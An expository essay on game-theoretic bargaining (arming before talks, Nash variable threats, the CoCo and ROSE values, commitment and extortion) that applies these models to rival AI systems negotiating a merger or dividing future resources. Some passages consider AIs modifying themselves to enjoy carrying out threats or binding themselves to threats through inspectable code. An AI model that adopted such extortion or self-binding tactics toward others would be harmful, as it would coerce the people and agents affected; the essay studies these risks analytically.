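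A much stronger party may not want to bargain. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) models two sides that first pay for fixed preparations, such as military hardware or lawyers, and then pay more only if they fight. When the sides expect to bargain, both prepare at similar levels, since preparations improve their terms. If they expect to fight instead, a much stronger side can prepare less than it would for bargaining, and its chance of winning is higher than the share it would get by bargaining. If preparations matter enough, the stronger side would rather commit to fighting from the start.

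*Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) finds a similar preference in the richer of two parties, if war does extra damage to whatever the winner seizes from the loser. The poorer party then has less reason to arm for a war than for a settlement, because war would ruin much of what it hoped to capture. The richer party might therefore commit to war before either side arms, if it could. Both results require the parties to commit in advance, because once they have armed, settling leaves both better off than fighting.

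### When the frontier is straight

Equal sacrifice has an advantage only when the frontier is curved. In the 100-unit example, where the frontier is straight, A expects 48 from a fight and B expects 32, so A's ideal payoff is 68 and B's is 52. Taking 10 from each ideal payoff gives 58 and 42. The split-the-surplus rule gives the same result by adding 10 to each fighting payoff. Kalai-Smorodinsky does too, because it puts each side halfway between its fighting payoff and its ideal payoff.

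This is true for any fighting payoffs. When the total is fixed, every unit that A adds to its own fighting payoff lowers B's ideal by exactly one unit, so nothing reduces the effect of A's guns. Two agents that value resources linearly, such as Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs when neither product helps to make the other, can't reduce their arming by switching among these rules, because all three give $s=\varphi$. To lower $s$, the parties need a rule that discounts some of what each could do in a fight, as the ROSE value does with the mere power to destroy.

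### When trade makes weapons unnecessary

Agents that can do more for each other have better prospects. In *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017), each side can use the disputed resource to make a good that the other can't make, and both need a mixture of the two goods. They trade after a settlement, but a war ends trade. A number $\sigma$, greater than 1, measures how easily one good can replace the other. The lower $\sigma$ is, the more the two sides gain from trade.

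At $\sigma = 2$, half the resource with trade is worth as much as all of it without trade. For any value up to 2, neither side arms under equal sacrifice, because each side's ideal outcome already leaves the other with enough to trade. Both sides do better under either ideal than in a fight, so the ideal payoffs no longer depend on how well either side would do in a war, and arming can't change the division.

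Under the split-the-surplus rule, when $\sigma$ is between 1.5 and 2, the parties may also remain unarmed, but there is a second equilibrium in which both arm. If neither has guns, buying one would win A nearly all of the resource but leave it with almost no one to trade with. If B already has guns, A does better to match them. Nash's solution always leads to some arming. With 50 units each and $\sigma = 2$, the formulas give the following results.

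| How the parties resolve the dispute | Guns each |
|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 0 |
| Nash's solution | 10 |
| Split the surplus | 0 or 16.7 |
| War | 25 |

When the goods are closer substitutes than this, all the rules lead to arming, and equal sacrifice leads to the least. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume two equal parties and a war that stops trade completely, and both assumptions favor the result. A conqueror that could learn to make the loser's goods would have less to lose from war. For a merger, the result suggests the danger of arming is smallest between agents whose aims complement each other and greatest between agents that want the same resources for different ends.

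### Arming once or arming every year

The models so far cover a single round of arming and bargaining. States that settle this year have to bargain again next year, and unless they can agree to disarm, they must keep paying for weapons. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) models rivals in this position whose dispute a war would end permanently. The more they value the future, the more a permanent victory is worth and the more each must spend to protect its bargaining position. If they value it enough and war isn't too destructive, they prefer to fight now and stop arming. *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (Chang and Luo, 2017) also finds that fighting can beat a settlement, because the arms that support a settlement are expensive.

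A permanent merger has an advantage over an armed truce because it would remove the need to arm every year. But the parties would be arming for a much larger prize. Suppose 100 units are in dispute every year, each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the flow. The whole future is worth 1,000 units today. If the parties merge under the split-the-surplus rule, each spends up to 200 units on guns beforehand in the fixed-prize model, for a combined total of up to four years' disputed income. At that maximum, each ends up with 300 units, compared with 200 from a war and 500 from a merger without arms.

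### What experiments have tested

These results come from theory, and laboratory evidence on the central mechanism is thin. Schaller and Skaperdas review three experiments on how unequal power affects the choice between bargaining and conflict:

- Sieberg and colleagues had players make alternating offers, with fixed and sometimes unequal chances of winning if they failed to agree. Players fought more often than theory predicted, but greater inequality did not make them fight more.
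- Kimbrough and colleagues let the players' own choices affect the odds, and offered a random device instead of bargaining as a way to avoid conflict. Inequality led to some extra conflict, though less than theory predicted.
- Herbst and colleagues compared fixed divisions with bargaining in which both players made demands. Unequal power increased conflict only when the players had to bargain, perhaps because they could not tell what the other would demand.

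None of the three tested the effect of investing in strength before bargaining. *The Costs of Conflict* comes closer to testing one part of the theory. It compares wars that destroy a fixed amount with wars that destroy more when the parties are better armed. Its models predict more cooperation in the second case, and in its experiment pairs of people repeatedly choose whether to split a resource or fight. A direct test of the argument against power-based weights would have people buy arms under different division rules and then bargain, and would measure their spending on arms under each rule.

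## Threats to create outcomes the other side hates

In the arming models, guns are useful because they win fights. But a party with no chance of winning can also improve its terms if it can produce an outcome that the other side would give up resources to prevent. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Stabbing himself would gain him nothing and hurt him far more than the householder, but the householder may still pay.

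Schelling separated threats like this from warnings. A country that promises to fight back if someone attacks it is only describing what it would want to do anyway. The man on the porch doesn't want to stab himself, so his threat works only if the householder believes he has somehow committed himself. (Schelling thought bloodshot eyes would help.)

### Nash's variable threats

Nash's 1950 solution starts from a disagreement point that the parties can't change. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) lets them choose it. In this model, as described in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), each side first commits to a threat, an action it must carry out if the talks fail. The two threats together determine what each side would get without an agreement. The sides then bargain from that point and reach Nash's original solution.

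Every pair of threats leads to a known agreement, so each side can choose its threat by working backward from the agreement it would produce. All these agreements lie on the Pareto frontier, so a threat that improves A's terms must worsen B's. The choice of threats is therefore a purely competitive game in which each side has a best threat, even though the parties cooperate afterward and neither expects to carry out its threat.

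The model is simplest when the parties can pay each other. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, write $s$ for the most that the two could produce together. If the threats would leave A with $d_A$ and B with $d_B$, A's share after bargaining is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s+\tfrac{1}{2}(d_A-d_B).$$

The split-the-surplus rule applies again, but now the parties choose $d_A$ and $d_B$. A's share depends only on the difference $d_A - d_B$, so A will prefer a threat that would lower its own payoff by 10 units and B's by 11 to one that would lower neither.

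In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, the first player would get 1 and the second would get 5 if each did what was best for itself. The first player can also reduce both payoffs to zero. It would never want to do this, since 1 is better than nothing, but the threat removes the second player's advantage. The two split the total of 6 equally, so the second player gives up 2 units to prevent an outcome that would hurt them both.

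### The CoCo value

Other economists proposed their own ways of taking threats into account. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that the solutions of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten all give the same answer when the parties can make side payments. They call this answer the CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive, because it comes from splitting a game into two parts. If the parties' actions give them payoffs $u_A$ and $u_B$, then

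$$(u_A,u_B)=\left(\tfrac{u_A+u_B}{2},\tfrac{u_A+u_B}{2}\right)+\left(\tfrac{u_A-u_B}{2},\tfrac{u_B-u_A}{2}\right).$$

In the first part, the parties have identical payoffs and are on the same team. In the second, whatever one gains the other loses. The CoCo value adds the best result the team could achieve to the result of the competitive part when both sides play it as well as they can. For A this is

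$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{x,y}(u_A+u_B)+\tfrac{1}{2}\max_x\min_y(u_A-u_B),$$

where $x$ is A's action, $y$ is B's, and either side may choose its action at random. The last term is the largest lead over B that A can guarantee.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors, who can each set up at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If both go to the beach, they share the customers and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most in total, $680, if only the second went to the airport. An equal split would give each $340. In the competitive part, both would go to the beach, where the first vendor earns $200 more than the second, so half of that difference, $100, moves from the second vendor's share to the first's. The CoCo value is therefore $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second. The second vendor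 earns only $80 at the airport, so the first pays it $160 to stay there.

The second vendor's threat to come to the beach is ordinary, since it would earn more there than at the airport. But the formula would treat the threat the same way if the vendor hated the beach and went only to spoil the first vendor's business. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor accepts this result for hot-dog sellers but warns that in richer settings, if everyone expects to divide gains by the CoCo value, everyone has a reason to invent "increasingly nasty ways to hurt their foes", which they can use as threats in negotiations without ever carrying them out.

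Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value from five axioms. One of them, that a player who gains an extra option can't end up with less, helps explain this problem. The axiom seems reasonable for an arbitrator who wants people to reveal all their options. But it also means that finding a new way to hurt the other side never lowers a player's share. Diffractor would give up this axiom to find a rule that rewards threats less.

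### What a threat is worth

Suppose A finds a new way to hurt B, which would cost A $c$ units to carry out and would cost B $h$. If the talks fail, A will now have $d_A-c$ and B will have $d_B-h$. The total they could share by agreeing is still $s$, so A's new share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(d_A-c)-(d_B-h)\big].$$

Subtracting A's old share leaves

$$\frac{h-c}{2}.$$

A threat therefore benefits its maker whenever it would hurt the target more than the maker, and the maker gains half the difference. In Diffractor's example, one player gains an option it doesn't care about and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. Here $h$ is 1,000 and $c$ is zero, so the option is worth $500. In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, reducing both payoffs to zero lowers the first player's payoff by 1 and the second player's by 5, which gives the 2 units that change hands. In their variant where the threat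 lowers its maker's payoff by 2 instead of 1, the transfer falls to 1.5.

In the earlier fight over 100 units, A expects 48 from a war and B expects 32, so splitting the surplus equally gives them 58 and 42. Suppose B gains a way to impose a loss worth 30 units on A, at no loss to itself, if the talks fail. This moves the disagreement point from (48, 32) to (18, 32), even though B is no more likely to win the war and would gain no resources by carrying out the threat. An agreement now saves 50 units instead of 20, and each side gets half of that, so A ends up with 43 and B with 57. To get back to 58 by ordinary arming, A would have to raise its chance of winning from 60% to about 79%.

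A also ends up with less than the 48 it could have expected from a war without the threat. The fighting payoff, which supporters of power-based weights describe as the least a party will accept, falls if the other side can add something worse to the war. A party can be sure of this minimum only if it knows what its rival could do to it and whether the rival would.

A could respond with a threat of its own. Suppose either side can prepare a threat for 5 units of outside funds, and carrying it out would cost the other side 30 and its maker nothing. The table shows what A and B have left after paying for their preparations.

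| | B prepares no threat | B prepares a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **A prepares no threat** | 58, 42 | 43, 52 |
| **A prepares a threat** | 68, 27 | 53, 37 |

Each side gains 10 units by preparing a threat, whatever the other does. If both prepare one, the split goes back to 58–42 and each side has wasted 5 units. If the talks then failed, a war would leave them with a combined 20 units instead of 80.

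When more than two parties have to agree, some can profit purely from their ability to obstruct the others. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, mention small lenders who obstruct a debt restructuring and city employees who make building permits expensive. In one of their models, a regulator can approve or block many people's projects. The regulator produces nothing, but its position is worth a quarter of the total output. If the projects need the approval of two regulators, the two positions together are worth about 42%, and if they need the approval of many, the regulators get almost all of the output. If either of two regulators can approve the projects alone, their combined share is only about 8%.

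Punishment reduces these payments. If the regulator would face a penalty equal to half the lost output for blocking the projects, its share falls from 25% to about 6%. Among rival AIs with no authority above them, carrying out a threat would have to hurt the AI that made it for some other reason.

The condition that $h$ must exceed $c$ comes from the way these rules divide the surplus. Schelling noted that a threat need not hurt its target more than its maker, since the owner of a new car can threaten to smash an old one with it. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, also rejects the idea that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the threatener. Both have in mind a threatener who makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If B could do this in the 100-unit example, A would accept anything above 18 units, and B could take almost 82. The threat would then be worth the full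 30 units to B, and B's own loss from carrying it out wouldn't affect how much B could demand.

### When threats are cheap

If A and B value only the resources they hold, each can threaten the other only so much. In the 100-unit example, the worst B can do to A is leave it with nothing, so A would lose the 48 units it expects from a war. A's share would fall by 24, to 34. Alexander's paperclip AI is in this position, since no outcome is worse for it than a universe without paperclips.

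A party that positively dislikes something can lose more than everything it owns. Suppose B can turn one unit of its own resources into something that A would give up $r$ units to avoid. If B commits to spending $c$ units on this when the talks fail, the harm to A is $rc$ and B's share rises by

$$\frac{(r-1)c}{2}.$$

When $r$ is 1, B gains nothing from the threat. But if $r$ is 10, each unit that B commits raises its share by 4.5 units, so B could take all 58 of A's units by committing about 13 of the 32 it would have after a war. If A gave in, B would spend none of those 13 units.

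It therefore matters how many resources it takes to create bad things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that some bad things take far fewer resources to create than any good things that could make up for them, but it doesn't estimate the ratio. Many good things need a lot to go right at once, which is some reason to expect that spoiling them takes fewer resources than creating them. But how much a party dislikes something depends on that party's values.

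Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources to use for things he doesn't value at all. Carrying out the threat would hurt Bob a great deal and Alice only a little, so $h$ is large and $c$ is small. If Alice cared about animals as much as Bob does, $h$ and $c$ would be equal and the threat would gain her nothing under the CoCo value. It would also be harder to threaten someone with no strong dislikes, except by taking or destroying what they have.

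A party is most vulnerable to such threats when it strongly dislikes something that its rival can make with few resources and doesn't mind. Two AIs with unrelated aims could easily be in this position, because neither has any reason to share the other's dislikes.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Nash saw that his model depended on commitment. Kuhn and colleagues quote his remark that a threatener must "be compelled to carry out his threat" if the other side refuses. In Nash's model, an umpire enforces contracts and commitments, but two rival AIs might not have one.

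Selten later gave a reason to dismiss threats that nobody enforces. He argued that a theory of rational behavior should prescribe sensible choices at every stage of a game, including those after a refusal. By this standard, the first player in Kohlberg and Neyman's example would not reduce both payoffs to zero after a refusal, so the second player could ignore the threat and keep its 5 units. Kohlberg and Neyman accept this for purely competitive play, but argue that players negotiating over side payments can't ignore such a threat.

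Diffractor finds the disagreement point behind the CoCo value suspicious for a similar reason. A threatener chooses its action because it expects the other side to give in, and if talks sometimes failed, it would wish it had committed to something else. Diffractor would take a disagreement point more seriously if each side were doing what is best for itself, given what the other is doing.

A commenter replied that this objection assumes agents will reconsider after a refusal. According to some theories of rational choice, an agent should choose the policy that works best overall and stick to it, even when a particular step leaves it worse off. Such an agent could rationally adopt a policy of carrying out its threats. The commenter also pointed out that Diffractor's alternative would give agents a reason to change their preferences before bargaining, so that their best action if bargaining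 broke down was also the one that improved their terms.

People who make threats already have ways to commit themselves to carrying them out. Schelling lists several, such as staking a reputation on the threat or handing the decision to an agent who is paid to carry it out. AIs might have stronger ones. MacAskill's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, suggests that some groups could modify themselves or make binding commitments to produce things that others regard as bad. An agent that modified itself to enjoy carrying out a threat would no longer need to be compelled, and $c$ would be negative.

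Anyone who thinks AIs could merge because they can make reliable commitments has to explain why they couldn't also commit to such threats. A merger works only if each side can bind itself to a deal it might later want to break, and the same ability to rewrite and inspect code would make it easier for an AI to bind itself to a threat. AIs might still be able to merge without being able to make reliable threats, for example if both parties had to cooperate to build the merged agent and neither could prove anything about its own code alone.

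A threat can also benefit the side making it when the target seriously doubts it would be carried out. Suppose A thinks there is a one-in-three chance that B would impose the loss of 30 units. A's expected loss is then 10, so the disagreement point is (38, 32). A's share falls from 58 to 53, and B gains 5 units.

Schelling notes that the target can also defend itself by committing, making itself unreachable, or seeming too stubborn to respond, but only before the other side commits. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that a public policy of never giving in can deter threateners, since breaking it would damage the target's credibility. But if both sides try to commit first, both may succeed. Schelling describes two bargainers who send binding final offers by letter. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and if the offers are incompatible, there is no deal. If one letter contains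 a threat and the other a refusal, the threatener has to carry out the threat, which neither side wanted.

### What carried-out threats could do to the future

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider what would happen if groups with different values bargained over the resources of the universe after the arrival of superintelligent AI. They are fairly hopeful about trade, because groups that want different things can often all get most of what they want, but they worry that threats could undo these gains. They ask whether a future in which some groups carry out threats could still be "mostly great", meaning that it achieves most of the possible value. Their answer depends on how the correct moral view adds up good and bad things.

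Some views put a ceiling on how good the future can be, so that after a certain point more good things add nothing. Suppose the ceiling is 100, and a future contains 1,000 units of good things and 50 units of bad things from carried-out threats. If a view subtracts the bad things before applying the ceiling, the total is 950, which still counts as 100, so the threats don't lower the future's value. If it applies the ceiling to the good things alone, the value is 100 − 50 = 50. With 200 units of bad things, that value would be −100, however many more good things there were.

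The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusions if carried-out threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of all resources.

| How the moral view counts value | Prospects for a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on goods minus bads, and bads don't weigh heavily | Likely |
| Ceiling on goods minus bads, and bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |
| Separate ceiling on goods, with a limit on bads that is at least as large | Unlikely, and the total is zero at best |
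| Separate ceiling on goods, with no limit on bads or a much larger one | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
| No ceiling, and bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain |
| No ceiling, and bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |

The uncertainty in the fifth row is more about trade than threats. If the holders of a view always want more resources, and so do their rivals, they may have little to offer each other. Without threats, trade would lead to a mostly great future on every view except those with no ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill are very unsure which moral view is right, and most of the views they consider are sensitive to carried-out threats, so they favor trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires some sacrifice. One proposal, surrogate goals, would have agents direct threats at something harmless.

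These conclusions depend on threats being carried out often enough to matter, and the essay gives no estimate of how likely that is. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they haven't looked into threats in much depth. They add that little public writing exists on the subject, partly because people worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

They also expect threats to do damage even when nobody carries them out. People who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion. In the table of prepared threats, if A refuses on principle to prepare one and B doesn't, A gets 43 units and B has 52 left, although A is the stronger side. People with such scruples often also care about what happens to others. That makes matters worse for A, because B can threaten to harm any group or creature that A wants to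 protect.

A law against threats would solve the problem if someone could enforce it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all sides would agree to one or that it would last. If both A and B would otherwise prepare threats, a ban would leave each of them 5 units better off. But if only B would prepare a threat, a ban would leave B 10 units worse off, and B would have no selfish reason to accept it.

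## The case for bargaining rules under which threats earn little

A law against threats needs someone to enforce it. A bargaining rule could deter some threats without an enforcer if both sides measured their gains from a disagreement point that threats can't move. Most such rules rest on the principle that a side's fallback should count only if that side would choose it for its own sake once talks had failed. A reader of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of a lender who will repossess a house if the homeowner stops paying the mortgage. The lender would rather have the house than an unpaid loan, so the homeowner should take the warning seriously. Schelling's example of a man who threatens to stab himself on a householder's porch fails the test, because the man gains nothing by doing it after the householder has refused his demand.

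The equal-sacrifice rule that Anbarci and colleagues studied can weaken the effect of any payoff from fighting. The principle here is more selective, because A keeps the advantage of an army it would really use but gains nothing from harm it would inflict only to improve its terms.

### An equilibrium as the fallback

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor first tried using a Nash equilibrium as the fallback. In a Nash equilibrium, each side does the best it can for itself, given what the other is doing. The parties then maximize their total payoff and split equally whatever the agreement adds.

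*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on cooperation between agents that can't communicate, describes a game in which the fallback determines whether the first player gains from bargaining. Without bargaining, each player gets 3 in equilibrium. The second player can also take an action that cuts the first player's payoff to −3 and its own to 2. Under Nash's model of variable threats, this action becomes the second player's fallback, and the agreement gives the second player 4.75 and the first 2.5, which is less than the first would get without bargaining. If the fallback is the equilibrium instead, Nash's solution gives each player 4.

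Diffractor prefers a broader concept, the correlated equilibrium, in which the parties may follow a shared random signal as long as neither would gain by disobeying it. A traffic light works this way. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute, and a mixture of any two is also a correlated equilibrium.

But many games have more than one equilibrium, and the proposal doesn't determine which to use. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other. Suppose each gets 6 if both swerve and −20 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 10. In one equilibrium A goes straight and B swerves, and in another B goes straight and A swerves. Both produce the largest possible total, 12, so an agreement adds nothing to split. A therefore gets 10 if the first equilibrium is the fallback and 2 if the second is, and the parties still have to bargain over which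 to use.

Diffractor also found no clear way to extend the proposal to many parties. The usual method is the Shapley value, which adds parties to a group in random order and gives each one the average of what it contributes on joining. To use it, we need to know what each possible group could get without the rest, which depends on whether the outsiders cooperate, act separately or fight each other.

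*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* finds a further problem with using the equilibrium as the disagreement point when some parties can leave the others out. In one of its examples, three players each get 3 in equilibrium, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. With the equilibrium as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives them only about 4.3 each and the third player 5.7, so the first two would do better to leave. In other games, some group would do better to leave any deal that gives all parties at least their equilibrium payoffs. The paper takes this as strong evidence against using the equilibrium.

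### When an agent can choose its whole policy

Any defense of the principle has to address the earlier objection that an agent may commit to a threat in advance and stick to it. In Chicken, A could adopt the policy of going straight if there is no agreement. If B can see this policy and concedes, A benefits and so has a reason to be the kind of agent that would keep to it. A refusal by B might then really lead to a crash, in which case an equilibrium fallback would measure the gains from agreement against an outcome that would never happen.

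The commenter who raised this objection suggested setting the disagreement point to match what actually happens when talks fail. Both sides would then have reason to prefer an agreement to a breakdown. But when an agreement succeeds, nobody observes the conflict it prevented, so the parties would have to learn from cases where other bargainers failed.

B can also choose a policy in advance, and could commit to never conceding. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argues that, at first sight, targets and threateners face the same decision. Targets want to refuse whatever threateners do, to discourage threats, while threateners want to carry out their threats whatever targets do, to discourage refusal. Any advantage for one side has to come from something else. Targets might be able to cooperate with each other, for example, but other circumstances could favor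 threateners.

DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents that plan in advance can avoid careless commitments, but still have an incentive to limit how far their decisions depend on each other's, which can leave them with incompatible demands. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but sees no strong reason to think that advanced AIs would all settle on similar bargaining procedures.

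The principle is therefore hard to defend as a requirement on every rational agent, but easier to defend as a norm that two agents might adopt because it gives them less reason to prepare threats. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and so should not use a threatened outcome as the baseline for measuring their gains. Refusal works if the target's policy is already in place when the threatener chooses its own.

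### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, to replace the CoCo value. It applies to parties that can pay each other. The simplest case is one in which only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. Bob has two options:

- 10 for Alice and 40 for himself
- 50 for Alice and 30 for himself

Left alone, Bob would take 40. The other option produces a larger total, 80 instead of 50, so an efficient agreement has Bob choose it. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob just enough to make the change worthwhile. He gives up 10 units by switching, so she pays him 10, and both end up with 40. (They get the same amount only because of the numbers in this example.)

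Suppose Bob finds a third option, which would give Alice −100 and himself 38. He would never choose it for its own sake, since he can get 40. But having it raises his CoCo value, which is half of the joint maximum plus half of the largest lead he can secure over Alice. Before, that lead was 30 and his value was 40 + 15 = 55. The threat increases the lead to 138 and his value to 40 + 69 = 109, which leaves Alice with −29. Bob's ROSE value remains 40, because his best payoff without an agreement hasn't changed.

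The table also includes a rule that starts from Bob's favorite option and splits the surplus equally. The last column shows the results if Bob comes to like hurting Alice a little more, so that the third option gives him 41.

| Rule | Bob's value without the threat | With the threat worth 38 to Bob | With the threat worth 41 to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 55 | 109 | 110.5 |
| Equal split from Bob's favorite option | 55 | 55 | 110.5 |
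| ROSE value | 40 | 40 | 41 |

The threat has no effect on the equal split as long as Bob slightly prefers another option. Once he prefers the threat, the value he receives doubles. Agents that can edit their own preferences would have an obvious reason to make this small change. Diffractor therefore wanted a rule under which small changes in preferences have only small effects, and the ROSE value meets this condition. Even if Bob becomes slightly sadistic, Alice has to give him only one more unit.

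### Why 40 is the only answer

For cases in which only one party acts, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only rule to meet five conditions. With the numbers above, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose Bob can choose only between the option worth 50 to Alice and 30 to himself, and a button that gives each of them 40. Alice will get at least 40 whatever he does, and Bob can secure 40 by pressing the button. Each party should get at least what it can be sure of alone. There are only 80 units to share, so each gets 40.
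2. Give Bob a device that can destroy any amount of either party's utility at no cost. Under a threat-resistant rule, the result stays the same.
3. Add Bob's original first option and the threat. He could already produce both by pressing the button and using the device, so adding them should change nothing.
4. Take away the button and the device. Bob has lost options, so he shouldn't gain. But he can still secure 40 with his original first option, so he gets exactly 40. The agreement shouldn't waste anything, so Alice gets the other 40.

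The last step depends on the assumption that extra options never hurt Bob. The CoCo value depends on the same assumption for both parties, and that assumption must be dropped once Alice can act too.

### When both parties can act

With two active parties, the ROSE value imagines that one of them moves first, and averages the results over both orders. Suppose A moves first and chooses $x$. Left alone, B would respond with whatever is best for B. A instead pays B just enough to choose the response that maximizes their joint total, and keeps what remains. The amount that A can extract in this way is

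$$S_A(x)=\max_y\big[u_A(x,y)+u_B(x,y)\big]-\max_y u_B(x,y).$$

The parties may still be able to do better if A changes its own action. B then offers A the most it could have extracted in exchange for A's part in the best joint plan, and B keeps the rest. Averaging the two orders gives A

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{x,y}(u_A+u_B)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max_x S_A(x)-\max_y S_B(y)\Big],$$

where either side may choose its action at random.

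The CoCo value has the same form, with A's guaranteed lead over B in place of the difference in brackets. Hurting B increases that lead, but it doesn't increase the surplus A can extract. If A's action does B 30 more units of harm, whatever B does in response, the joint total and the payoff B would have without A's payment both fall by 30, so the two changes cancel out.

The ROSE value also changes some deals that involve no spite. In Kalai and Kalai's hot-dog vendor example, the CoCo value gives the first vendor $440 and the second $240, while the ROSE value gives them $560 and $120. If the first vendor leads, it offers the second just enough to match the $100 that the second would earn by sharing the beach. If the second leads, it can get only $140. The second vendor therefore gets half as much under the ROSE value as under the CoCo value, even though working at the beach was an ordinary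 fallback.

One reader gave a simpler example, in which a baker can either sell a loaf to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays him a cent, which doesn't cover the cost of the ingredients. The reader suggested that they agree on a price before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, Alice would then have to pay at least that much. Similarly, a rule that removes the reward for building weapons before a merger could also remove the reward for productive investments made before the talks.

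### The condition that has to go

Chicken shows why extra options must sometimes hurt the player who has them. With the payoffs above, the game is symmetric, so the ROSE value gives each driver 6. If A's car has never had a steering wheel, B's best response is to swerve, which gives B 2 and A 10. The ROSE value gives the same payoffs in this case, so having a steering wheel lowers A's payoff by 4.

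The CoCo value gives A 6 with or without the wheel. If A can't swerve, B can threaten to crash, which would hurt both equally and wipe out A's lead. B would lose 22 units by crashing instead of swerving, so it would never want to crash for its own sake. The assumption that having more options never hurts a player is safe for the CoCo value only because the rule gives weight to such threats. Similarly, according to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, one of Nash's axioms in 1953 was that taking away some of a player's strategies can't improve that player's result.

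Diffractor argues in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that we might make concessions to someone who will otherwise unavoidably hurt us. That doesn't mean we should make them to someone who could have chosen differently. But a party can deliberately make the harm unavoidable, like a driver who throws away a working steering wheel. If the parties apply the ROSE value only to the options that remain, A gains 4 units by doing this before the talks. To remove the incentive, they would have to know what options A started with and take them into account.

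To extend the ROSE value to more than two parties, Diffractor had to give up the standard Shapley method. In one example, the members of a shared house negotiate with a bomb that counts as a player. The bomb loses 1 unit if it doesn't explode, and can guarantee itself 0 by exploding. Because every group would rather have someone else compensate the bomb for not exploding, the Shapley method gives it only slightly more than −1, so it would do better to explode. Diffractor instead places all the parties in a random order of initiative and lets each extract what it can from those after it. Everyone then gets at least what they could secure alone.

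### What to do about an unfair demand

A party that follows one of these rules may meet another that follows a different one. Always giving in invites larger demands, but always refusing means that a small disagreement about fairness can lead to war. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a solution from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is to accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other party gains nothing by making it.

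Suppose one player offers another $4 out of $10, and the second player thinks $5 would be fair. The second player accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. The first player then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, and would have done better by offering $5. The second player would accept an offer of $1 about 55% of the time.

The same method works in the fight over 100 units. Suppose B thinks a 58–42 split in A's favor is fair, but A demands 60 because it has a 60% chance of winning a war. A expects 48 from a war. If B accepts the demand with probability just under 5/6, A expects slightly less than the 58 it would get from the split B thinks is fair, since 5/6 × 60 + 1/6 × 48 = 58. The chance of war is then slightly more than one in six, even though the two sides are only 2 units apart. If A demanded 68, B would have to refuse at least half the time.

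The method needs a clear final offer. If B might accept a better offer later, A can start with a greedy one and lose little when B refuses. In one commenter's example, A first asks for $9 of the $10, which succeeds about half the time, and otherwise settles for $5, for an average of $7. B could commit to ignoring later offers, but it would then miss good deals when A had changed its mind for honest reasons. Commenters on the essay found no way to allow for new information without also allowing this trick.

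### Threats that depend on the answer

The ROSE value's resistance to threats is limited. Diffractor's theorem covers only harm that a party can add to any of its actions and that has the same effect however the other party responds. It doesn't cover most threats, which take effect only if the other party refuses.

Suppose A and B each name a division of the 100 units, and they fight unless the two match. A can extract 68 units by insisting on a division that leaves B with its fighting payoff of 32. B can extract 52 in the same way. The formula gives A 50 + (68 − 52)/2 = 58, the same as splitting the surplus equally.

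Now suppose B acquires a weapon that can impose a loss of 30 on A at no cost to B. If B must decide whether to use it at the same time as it names a division, the weapon gains it nothing. But suppose B can set it to go off only if A refuses. A then expects 18 from refusing, so B can extract 82, and A's value drops to 43. A loses as much as it did to the same threat under the split-the-surplus rule.

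| Extra harm available | CoCo value (A, B) | ROSE value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58, 42 | 58, 42 |
| B can impose a loss of 30, whatever A does | 43, 57 | 58, 42 |
| B can impose a loss of 30 only if A refuses | 43, 57 | 43, 57 |
| B can impose a loss of 200 only if A refuses | −42, 142 | 34, 66 |
| Each can impose a loss of 200 only if the other refuses | 58, 42 | 50, 50 |

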